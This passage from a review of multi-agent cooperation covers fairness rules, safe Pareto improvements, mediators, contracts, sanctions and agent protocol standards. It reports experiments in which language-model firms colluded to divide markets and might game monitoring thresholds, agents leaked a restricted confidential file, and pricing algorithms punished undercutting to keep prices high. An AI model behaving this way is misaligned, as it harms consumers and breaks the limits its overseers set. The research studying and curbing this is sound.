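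The amTFT figures come from agents that knew each other's rewards, which real companies might not reveal. In the asymmetric coin game, nearly all the LOLA agents favoured equality, so the game offers little evidence about LOLA agents with different ideas of fairness. The researchers also discarded some failed training runs, including ones in which utilitarian agents had learned the egalitarian outcome.

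### Agents that can change their rule

An agent with one fixed welfare function can't adapt to a partner with another. In the asymmetric coin game, it may even treat the partner's idea of fairness as cheating and punish it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which accept a set of welfare functions W instead of a single one. Each agent works as follows:

1. It picks a rule from its set, either at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
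2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, it picks again from its own set.
3. If the partner is defecting instead, it punishes the partner as before.

An agent that first checks whether its partner follows a different fairness rule avoids punishing it just for having another standard. If two agents both accept the sum rule and the equality rule and each picks one at random, they have an even chance of matching on each attempt, so they need two attempts on average.

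In repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of fairness rules did not overlap. Agents can keep switching rules until both use one they share, but this cannot work if neither ever tries a rule that the other accepts.

Results were less tidy in the asymmetric coin game:

| First agent accepts | Second accepts sum only | Second accepts equality only | Second accepts both |
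|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making the second agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69. When the agents swapped the same two rules, they scored 0.92, probably because rules conflict only when each player follows the one that favours it. If the less favoured player accepts maximising the total and the other is willing to share, neither asks for more than the other will give.

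However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts both rules and its partner accepts only the equality rule, the pair always ends up with equality. A principal can therefore gain by giving its agent a narrow idea of fairness that suits the principal.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose one pair of agents is in equilibrium at payoffs of 4, 1, another is in equilibrium at 2, 2, and the first pair's row agent meets the second pair's column agent. The row agent can't average more than 2, or the row player in the second pair would have gained by switching to it. The column agent can't average more than 1, for the same reason in the first pair. They could reach those limits by meeting at each concert a third of the time and missing each other the rest of the time. An agent designed to exceed these limits against partners with other rules would no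 longer be part of an equilibrium, so someone could exploit it.

### Choosing agents as a game between principals

The principals' choice of agents is itself a game. Suppose each principal can deploy an agent that accepts only the rule that suits its principal, or one that accepts both. In the long run, ignoring the first few misses, the average payoffs in the asymmetric game are:

| | Column's agent accepts only the worst-off rule | Column's agent accepts both |
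|---|---|---|
| Row's agent accepts only the sum rule | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row's agent accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents do well together, but either principal could gain by deploying a stubborn one instead. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one agent is stubborn and the other is flexible. The payoffs are 4, 1 in one equilibrium and 2, 2 in the other. The principals therefore face their original disagreement again, this time over which of them should deploy the flexible agent.

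Agreeing on a welfare function would not fully solve this, because different pairs of agents can maximise the same function. For example, two principals who both want their agents to take turns must still settle who goes first. Principals therefore also need to agree on which equilibrium their agents will play.

Agents may also need to agree on beliefs. When agents have private information, each needs to know what the others initially believe about it (their priors), and many different priors can be reasonable. Torges calls this the "prior selection problem".

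Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 10 by giving in and 50 if the threat were carried out, so it should give in if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threatener is committed to following through. Suppose the target puts the chance at 10%, but the threatener thinks the target puts it at 30%. The threatener commits because it expects the target to give in. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

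This could not happen if both agents used the same estimate and knew that they did. If the estimate were above 20%, the target would give in, and if it were below 20%, the threatener would have no reason to commit. A shared estimate therefore prevents the threat from being carried out, but it doesn't prevent extortion. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not be a safe way to produce a shared estimate, because the target gains by understating its own. Developers could instead agree on a method for calculating the estimate from data that both agents can see.

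Developers choose how their agents form beliefs and select equilibria, so they can coordinate with each other on both before deployment. Torges argues that developers are better placed to do this than the agents. Agents that disagree about fairness will probably also disagree about how to resolve that disagreement, since any procedure favours someone. Developers know less than the agents do about which rule will favour them.

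The asymmetric game shows how such ignorance can help. If a developer expects its agents to be the row player half the time, their average payoff is 2.5 if everyone goes to Bach and 2 if everyone goes to Stravinsky, so two such developers would both choose Bach. A developer that expects its agents to be the row player less than a third of the time would still prefer Stravinsky.

Torges does not think agreement is guaranteed, because developers may be racing one another or may not know the problem exists. They could avoid the problem by building a single joint system, but they would have to bargain over its goals. Agreements between companies on technical standards could also help.

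### Agreeing only on what happens when agents clash

Principals may be able to help themselves without agreeing on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider two countries that want the same desert. Each leaves it to a representative to demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives will bring one. Their remaining choice is:

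| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war. To avoid war, they publicly tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat conflicting demands as if the outcome were still worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.

The representatives face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. But an unarmed clash is actually worth 1 to each country, and the other three outcomes are worth the same as they would have been with armies. So neither country can do worse, and both do better whenever their representatives would have gone to war. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, for example, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

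Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Every principal does at least as well as it would have by default, whichever equilibrium the agents play, so the principals don't have to predict which one it will be. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that removing options that are always worse doesn't affect the agents' choices, and that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a person who decides which of several games other people will play.

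The same idea could help principals with different views of fairness. In the asymmetric game, each agent could name a concert instead of going to one. If both name the same concert, they go to it. If they differ, the principals toss a fair coin to decide which of the two concerts both agents attend. The agents still choose as if a disagreement were worth 0. A row agent that follows the sum rule and a column agent that follows the worst-off rule would always disagree, so their principals would average 3 and 1.5 instead of getting nothing.

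A row principal who expects to get 4 because the column agent will give way would refuse to simply toss the coin at the start. Under the other arrangement, that principal still gets 4 if the column agent does give way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make the same point about the game of chicken, where each side may expect to win and so reject any compromise.

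### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The principals still have to agree on which improvement to use. After a disagreement, they could send both agents to Bach, send both to Stravinsky, or toss a coin. All three are better for both principals than having the agents go to different concerts, but the row principal prefers Bach and the column principal prefers Stravinsky. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a principal can accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still gain.

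In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), agents bargain as usual, but if they clash, they propose better outcomes and accept one that both have proposed. According to a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, this can leave every agent at least as well off as if it had conceded completely. In the asymmetric game, that would mean a payoff of at least 2 for the row player and at least 1 for the column player. The result depends on what agents believe about partners that refuse to take part.

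A more serious problem is that agents may demand more if clashes become less harmful. In the desert example, if the representatives treated an unarmed clash as worth 1, demanding would always be the better choice. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 by default would be worse off, so the change would no longer be safe.

The agents must therefore keep bargaining as if clashes were still as harmful as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent should make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement. It may be hard to verify that an agent does this. Even if the agents comply, their principals might choose more aggressive agents because clashes now do less harm.

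Sauerberg and Oesterheld change the real payoffs in a way that preserves each player's incentives, so agents don't need to act as if harmless outcomes were harmful. Without further tools, this method can't produce an improvement in Bach or Stravinsky. Both matched outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so their payoffs have to stay the same, and raising the payoffs for failing to match would then change how the agents play. Side payments make an improvement possible when the payoffs are 4, 1 and 2, 2.

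The assumption that agents play similar games the same way is also doubtful for language models. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light" in Cat & Dog, the GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often, although the payoffs were unchanged. If new labels alone can change an agent's choices, new instructions might too. A principal whose agent would have won under the old instructions could then end up worse off.

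The timing of commitments also matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that two AI systems could each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. Such commitments could rule out a safer arrangement later. The Center's researchers have also found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. For now, developers would probably have to design such arrangements themselves rather than leave this to their agents.

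## Mediators, contracts and sanctions

Safe Pareto improvements make a clash less harmful but don't resolve the agents' dispute. Designers can also set up institutions that change what the agents do. A mediator acts on the agents' behalf, a contract sets payments between them, and a sanction penalizes some choices.

### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that agents can let choose their actions for them. It announces in advance what it will do for those who delegate, depending on who else has delegated. Agents can still act for themselves.

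In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then never does worse by delegating than by acting alone. If the other player delegates, delegating too yields 6, while acting alone yields at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same effect as defecting, which was already the best reply.

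A mediator can also achieve more than recommendations that agents may ignore. In the earlier game of two firms that may expand, each gets 5 if both stay small, but either would gain by expanding. A mediator could keep both firms small if both delegate, and expand the delegating firm if only one does. A firm that refuses to delegate then gets at most 2, so both have a reason to delegate. Their combined payoff is 10, compared with 9.33 under the analyst's private advice.

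In Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2, a mediator could toss a fair coin when both players delegate, giving each an average of 2.5. Choosing what the mediator should do when only one player delegates is harder. If it yields on that player's behalf, the other player can get 3 by staying out and insisting. If it insists, the other player gets at most 2 by staying out and would rather delegate. But if the other player never gives way, insisting leaves both with nothing.

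*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a combination of actions gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, a suitable mediator or contract can make that combination an equilibrium outcome. Repeating the game can do the same if the players value future payoffs enough.

They also note that bad equilibria can survive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by delegating to the mediator if the other always defects. The theorem also doesn't determine which concert the players attend in Bach or Stravinsky. Attending either concert together gives each player more than the mixed equilibrium's payoff of 1.2, so a mediator could support either one, and the players would disagree about which mediator to use.

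### Paying for agreement

A contract specifies payments between the players that depend on what they do. In the asymmetric game, the payoffs are 4, 1 if both go to Bach and 2, 2 if both go to Stravinsky. Suppose the row player pays the column player an amount t whenever both go to Bach. Their payoffs there become 4 − t and 1 + t. The column player now prefers Bach if t is above 1, and the row player still prefers it if t is below 2, so any payment between 1 and 2 makes Bach better for both.

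The players must still agree on the amount. A payment of 1 leaves the row player with 3 and the column player with 2, and a payment of 2 reverses these payoffs. These are the payoffs of the symmetric game, so the players have as much at stake in bargaining over the payment as they had in choosing a concert in that game. The row player may also refuse to pay anything if it expects the column player to give way without a contract.

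Payments can produce agreement here because the players get 5 in total from Bach and only 4 from Stravinsky. In the symmetric game the total is 5 at either concert, so no payment can make both players prefer the same concert. If the row player paid the column player 0.5 at Bach, each would get 2.5, the same as their average payoff from choosing the concert by a fair coin toss, but the column player would still prefer Stravinsky with no payment.

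The players still have to coordinate after signing the contract, because both outcomes remain equilibria. With a payment of 1.5, each player gets 2.5 if both go to Bach and 2 if both go to Stravinsky. They now agree that Bach is better, and it is also the safer choice. They could remove the Stravinsky equilibrium by adding a clause that makes the column player pay more than 2 for going to Stravinsky. The column player would then always go to Bach and never pay the penalty.

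Contracts need someone to enforce them and something of value that the players can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that value can be lost in a transfer, since an object may be worth much less to someone who doesn't share its owner's emotional attachment. They also cite Jackson and Wilkie's proof that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

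### Institutions proposed by language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models can use and design these institutions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models.

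For mediators and contracts, each agent first wrote a proposal. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator (or accept the winning contract) and played the game.

The table compares these institutions with repeated play and with two reputation systems. A score of 0 means the payoff from everyone defecting, and 1 means the payoff from everyone cooperating. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common:

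| Institution | Score with equal numbers of each model | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The proposals often worked, but not reliably. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, but the rates were lower in the other two games. Contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, in 94% of public-goods proposals and 81% of prisoner's dilemma proposals. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

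One good proposal was often enough, because agents could vote for proposals other than their own. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better in the mixed population.

A contract can also leave the players who sign it with very unequal payoffs. In the public-goods game, each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. With contracts available, Claude averaged 0.85, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though its payoff varied widely across the three repetitions.

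In these dilemmas, unlike in Bach or Stravinsky, the agents can easily tell which outcome an institution should support. The researchers also ran one coordination game, a stag hunt, in which coordinating was worth 5. The average payoff was 3.67 with no institution, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.33 with a contract, the smallest improvement of any institution. Contracts barely changed the results for GPT-4o and Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

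The models' ability to write and recognise workable proposals should carry over to games with conflicting preferences, but their agreement on a proposal may not. In Bach or Stravinsky, each agent could propose a mediator that sends both players to that agent's favourite concert, and vote only for its own proposal. The random tie-break would then pick the concert, as a fair coin would. Without a vote, according to Tewolde and colleagues, agents could face a severe coordination problem just choosing among similar proposals.

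### Fines that can be lifted

A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule or convention. In the evenly split population described earlier, with payoffs of 3 and 2, an agent that prefers A averages 1.5 by playing A and would average 1 by switching to B. An expected fine above 0.5 for playing A would make switching worthwhile. The expected fine is the amount times the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 2 with a 30% chance of detection is enough, at 0.6.

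Once everyone plays B, the designer can lift the fine, because an agent that went back to A alone would match nobody and get 0 instead of 2. The designer could lift it as soon as fewer than 40% of the population play A, since B is then the better choice for everyone even without the fine. Agents that prefer A end up with 2 instead of 1.5, so the fine benefits them too.

In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a fine above 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice, but only while the fine is in place. Repeated play could replace the fine if the players punish defection themselves.

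An early experiment shows the difference. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, had pairs of very simple learners play three games for 4,000 episodes. A separate planning agent learned to give them extra rewards and penalties. The researchers then switched the planner off for another 4,000 episodes. The table shows how likely both players were to cooperate, averaged over ten runs:

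| Game | Never a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium. In chicken, it partly broke down because both players holding back is not an equilibrium. A planner that had given one player the bolder role would have steered the players to a stable but unequal outcome.

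In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner also learned to start by rewarding cooperation and to rely later on penalties for defection. This order requires fewer interventions, because there are few cooperators to reward at first and few defectors to punish later.

When the planner could only move rewards from one player to the other, cooperation in the stag hunt fell to 69%, with large differences between runs. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in this game is to make hunting hare together less attractive and hunting stag together more attractive. A planner that only moves rewards between players cannot do this, because it cannot raise or lower both players' rewards at once.

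A temporary fine may also fail if it ends too soon. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers a mediator that pays learners to move to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator knows only that the learners' average regret will shrink towards zero at or above a known rate. The paper shows that no fixed total of payments can guarantee success, because a learner could ignore any fixed sum and its average loss per round would still become negligible over enough rounds.

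If agents that prefer A expect a fine to lapse next week, they may pay it and wait. A designer should therefore end the fine when a set share of agents has switched, not on a set date.

The fine can also harm agents that switch because of it. Suppose a match on an agent's favourite is worth 6 and a match on the other option is worth 2. In an even split, with each agent playing its favourite, each averages 3. An expected fine above 2 for playing A would still move everyone to B, and B would still persist after the fine ended. But agents that prefer A would get 2 instead of 3. A convention that survives without penalties may therefore still leave some agents worse off than before.

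### Written principles and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clear written rule would make penalties unnecessary in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms could collude without talking if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival.

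The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also contained principles forbidding collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, and a second program applied penalties from a published list. The penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and then to a temporary suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.

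The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with copies of themselves and with one another. Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how specialised the firms were and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the equilibrium of a single round:

| Condition | Average grade | Runs graded 3 or 4 | Runs graded 4 |
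|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Written principles | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average grade for all six pairings. The written principles had little overall effect, though pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the principles (average grade 3.60) than without them (2.93).

The design uses the same arithmetic as the fine on option A. Collusion stops paying when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The programs had to act often, issuing 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty or warning.

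Those results may overstate the benefit of enforcement. The grades were based on specialisation and market dominance, the same things the monitoring program looked for, so firms could have learned to stay below the thresholds while limiting competition in other ways. Total profits fell by about 16%, which fits a real decline in collusion, but the fines account for some of the drop. The enforced condition also gave firms regular notices about their status and how to improve it, so they had more information as well as stronger incentives. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms is a narrow test.

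Written rules can work well elsewhere. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), agents held a confidential file and could pass it to an outside organisation that could do the job better. With no rule, agents broke the file's restrictions in 46 of 384 episodes. A detailed written rule reduced this to zero, as did the best of the enforced rules.

The tasks differ in ways that could explain the gap. Passing on a forbidden file is a single, recognisable act, and an agent that first asked for approval could earn almost as much. Market division develops over many rounds, and a firm that avoids it gives up profit each time. A written rule that picks one convention in Bach or Stravinsky is closer to the file case, because an agent loses nothing by following it once the others do.

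### Rules that groups enforce themselves

Designers of software agents worked on such rules long before language models. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are constraints that a designer imposes on all agents in a system. For example, a designer might require all robots in a warehouse to keep to the right. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that social laws remove bad equilibria and prevent coordination failures, but otherwise leave agents free to make their own decisions.

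A designer can make it impossible to break a social law, for instance by having a platform reject messages in the wrong format. Otherwise someone has to detect and penalise violations. In games like Bach or Stravinsky, though, a law such as "the agent with the lower identification number insists" is mostly self-enforcing, because an agent that breaks it misses its partner and gets nothing. Laws against colluding or overusing a shared resource need more enforcement.

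Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast developed an account of how groups provide that support without a police force. As summarised in *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), the group needs an institution, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, that publicly classifies each action as punishable or not. Ordinary members then punish offenders, with anything from criticism to exclusion. The arrangement is stable when most members comply most of the time to avoid punishment.

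Sarkar and colleagues argue that group punishment turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination. Suppose an agent gains 3 by breaking a rule, and each member who objects reduces that gain by 1. Deterring the agent takes four objectors, because three only cancel the gain. If members disagree about what counts as a violation, their objections are spread across different acts and deter nobody. The folk theorem implies that many punishment schemes could sustain cooperation, so the group must settle on one.

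Like the shared coin in Bach or Stravinsky, the classifying institution gives everyone a common signal, in this case about which actions to punish. If each member is better off punishing according to the signal as long as the others do too, the scheme is a correlated equilibrium. But a group may contain several would-be authorities, and a newcomer has to find out which one the others obey.

### Learning rules from sanctions

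Sarkar and colleagues built an agent for this task and placed it in a simulated farming village where one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers followed fixed scripts and criticised anyone who broke the rule they recognised. Before each action, the agent's added "normative module" used a language model, GPT-4, to predict whether the villagers would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. The agent then gave more weight to chieftains whose predicted reactions matched the villagers'.

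When several chieftains competed, the agent with the module harvested the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit. In another test, the village had one chieftain, whom everyone else ignored. The agent with the module learned to ignore the chieftain too when five other villagers could criticise it, but not when only one could. Without the module, the agent often kept obeying the chieftain despite the criticism.

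The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the scripted villagers lost nothing by criticizing. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn an existing order, but not that a group of such agents would create or maintain one.

The task is much harder when the sanction comes without an explanation. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer among agents discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Otherwise they replied "No response." The study used 48 arbitrary rules that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

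Newcomers that remembered only the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rules, even when they used a leading model such as Claude Sonnet. Adding a module that looked for rules and edited the newcomer's messages helped a lot, but success varied with the model, the module's design and the type of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol. The newcomers copied these habits as well as the real rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Modules that paid attention to sanctions copied the habits somewhat less, but still copied them.

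Giving the habits a drawback did not help. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and had some established agents perform habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Newcomers could have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule, but their accuracy and their compliance with the rule both fell sharply. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the module, both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children did so less when copying had a drawback.

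This matters for equilibrium selection because copied habits can spread. If newcomers imitate everything established agents do, and later arrivals imitate the newcomers, one agent's accidental habit could become a convention. Designers can reduce the risk by publishing the rules and stating which rule each sanction is for. Unlike "No response", the villagers' criticism identified the rule it was for.

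### Bad rules, reluctant enforcers and the choice of rule

Enforcement works just as well for bad rules as for good ones. Anagnou and Salge cite a result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences, and that which behaviour becomes stable depends on historical accident. Suppose every agent must run a pointless check that costs 1, and the others impose a fine of 2 on any agent that skips it. Each agent then does best by complying, although all of them would be better off without the rule.

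AI agents can arrive at harmful rules of this kind without being instructed to. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to start temporary price wars to punish any algorithm that undercut the others. These sanctions kept prices high, but the exact prices differed across 1,000 runs with identical settings, depending on how each run happened to unfold.

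Arbitrary rules are not necessarily harmful. Wynn and colleagues cite work arguing that dress codes, greetings and other "silly rules" help keep a system of norms stable. But a rule's stability is not evidence of its value, so someone outside the group needs to check how the rule affects welfare.

Enforcers also need a reason to act. Objecting to a violation takes effort and may provoke retaliation, while the whole group benefits from the deterrence, so each member would prefer to leave it to others. Sarkar and colleagues note that designers usually solve this by rewarding agents for punishing the right actions, or by letting them gain when a competitor is punished. A group could also punish members who fail to punish, but it would then have to coordinate on and enforce another rule.

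The problem is smaller for conventions than for social dilemmas. Once everyone in the split population plays B, mismatches are enough to deter deviation, so someone has to take on the burden of enforcement only during the switch. A platform could automate that work, as in the Cournot experiment, but its operator would then need the right incentives.

The hardest objection is that someone must choose the rule. In the split population, a fine on A raises the average payoff of agents that prefer B from 1.5 to 3, and that of agents that prefer A from 1.5 to 2. A fine on B does the reverse. Both groups prefer either fine to no fine, but each wants it to fall on the other's option, so choosing the rule is itself a game of Bach or Stravinsky.

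A contract could make the choice fairer. If the agents that prefer B paid the others an average of 0.5 per encounter, everyone would get 2.5. But once the population had switched, it would stay on B without the payments, and the agents making them would gain by stopping. The others could do little about it, because in a population of 1,000, more than 400 of the 500 agents that prefer A would have to return to it together to benefit. The agents that prefer A therefore need a binding promise of compensation before the fine begins.

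## Common protocols for agents from different companies

Companies face the same kind of dispute when they choose technical standards for their agents. Every company gains if agents from different developers can work together, but each usually gains most if its own design becomes the standard.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the choice of a common design as a game between two companies. Each gets C if both adopt the same design and B if each keeps its own, where C is greater than B. The company whose design wins also gets an extra benefit, D. If C is 2, D is 1 and B is 0, the companies are playing Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of 3 for the company whose design wins and 2 for the other. The extra benefit can come from patents, existing customers or a head start in building products. When D is close to zero, the companies may be able to agree in a meeting.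 As D grows, they push harder for their own designs.

### Committees, markets and a mixture of the two

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways of reaching a standard. In a committee, two companies negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. This causes delay because each holds out, hoping the other will give way, as in the war of attrition described earlier. In a market, one company commits to its design without negotiating and the other follows, but if both commit at once, their products are incompatible.

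Farrell and Saloner found that negotiating in a committee was slower than letting companies commit on their own, but more likely to produce a common standard. The committee did better overall, even after accounting for the delay. A hybrid, in which companies negotiate but may also commit on their own, did better still.

A simplified version shows where these results come from. Suppose the payoffs are 3 and 2 for a common standard and 0 for incompatible products, and each month of delay reduces the value of any outcome by 10%. Committee members meet monthly and agree if exactly one gives way. In the market, each company decides every month whether to launch its design or wait. In the hybrid, companies that fail to agree at a meeting may launch that same month. If both companies follow the same mixed strategy, the results are:

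| Arrangement | Chance of a common standard | Average month in which the matter ends | Expected payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 74% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Committee | 100% | 3.7 | 1.96 |
| Hybrid | 83% | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| Coin toss at the start | 100% | 1 | 2.50 |

Committee members insist on their own design 84% of the time, because a clash delays them by only a month. Agreement takes so long that each expects slightly less than the 2 it would get by adopting the rival's design at once. The hybrid's lead over the committee is small and depends on details such as what happens when both companies give way. If they tossed a coin instead of meeting again, the committee would lead by 2.09 to 2.07.

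*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) notes that when companies are in symmetric positions in Farrell and Saloner's 1988 model, an immediate random choice beats a committee that negotiates until one company gives in. However, a random choice may pick the worse design. In Farrell and Simcoe's own model, each company privately knows how good its design is. A company with a better design gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better design wins.

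Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much the designs differ in quality and how much each company cares about winning. Suppose each design's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the winner gets 3 times the quality of the chosen design while the loser gets 2 times. By Farrell and Simcoe's formula, the committee is then worth about 18% more than a coin toss. If the designs are almost equally good, the committee is worth 20% less. Even with the wide range of quality, a coin toss is better if the winner gets more than about 2.4 times as much as the loser.

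Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral participant who knows nothing about the designs can sometimes improve on both methods by letting the companies argue for a while and then choosing a design at random. Licensing rules that limit what the winner can charge also shorten the dispute. Standards bodies discourage the more obvious remedy of paying the other side to concede, partly because such payments could break competition law.

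A standard also succeeds only if companies use it once a committee has chosen it. Saloner's *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (1988) describes a contest over the Unix operating system between a group including IBM and DEC and a group of AT&T's allies. The IBM group let a technical staff choose the standard instead of waiting for consensus. Saloner expected this to be faster, but warned that a large company might leave after losing several decisions. Consensus is slow, but the companies that reach it are willing to carry out the result.

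### Agreement and rivalry among agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to outside tools and databases. It came under shared governance in December 2025, when the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched a joint extension that lets MCP tools display interactive screens. The Agentic AI Foundation says its neutral governance made the collaboration possible. This claim serves the foundation's interests, but it fits the theory. A company that gives up control of its design loses part of the extra benefit D, so its rivals lose less by adopting the design.

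Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), developers previously had to write custom code for every pair of frameworks. Ten frameworks would need 45 connections, but with a common protocol each needs only one.

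Agent2Agent joined the same foundation in August 2026, with support from more than 150 organisations. It complements MCP, which links agents to tools, by linking agents to each other. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol was a direct rival until IBM merged it into Agent2Agent in 2025.

Payments are less settled. 황 (2026), in *[크립토24] 에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*, a Korean opinion article by a company's security chief, sorts the main proposals by what they do:

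| Task | Proposals | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering and checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe), Universal Commerce Protocol (Google and Shopify) | Rivals |
| Proving that an agent may pay | AP2 (begun by Google, now at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group) | Complements the others |
| Moving the money | x402 (begun by Coinbase, now at the Linux Foundation), MPP (Stripe and Tempo) | Rivals |

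Google's checkout protocol uses AP2 to authorize payments, and AP2 has an extension for x402. Companies are therefore competing to set the default protocol for each task, and one company can set the default for several. When the x402 Foundation formally launched in July 2026, its site reported about 75 million payments in the previous 30 days, worth $24 million in total, or an average of 32 cents each. Fixed fees make card payments that small uneconomic.

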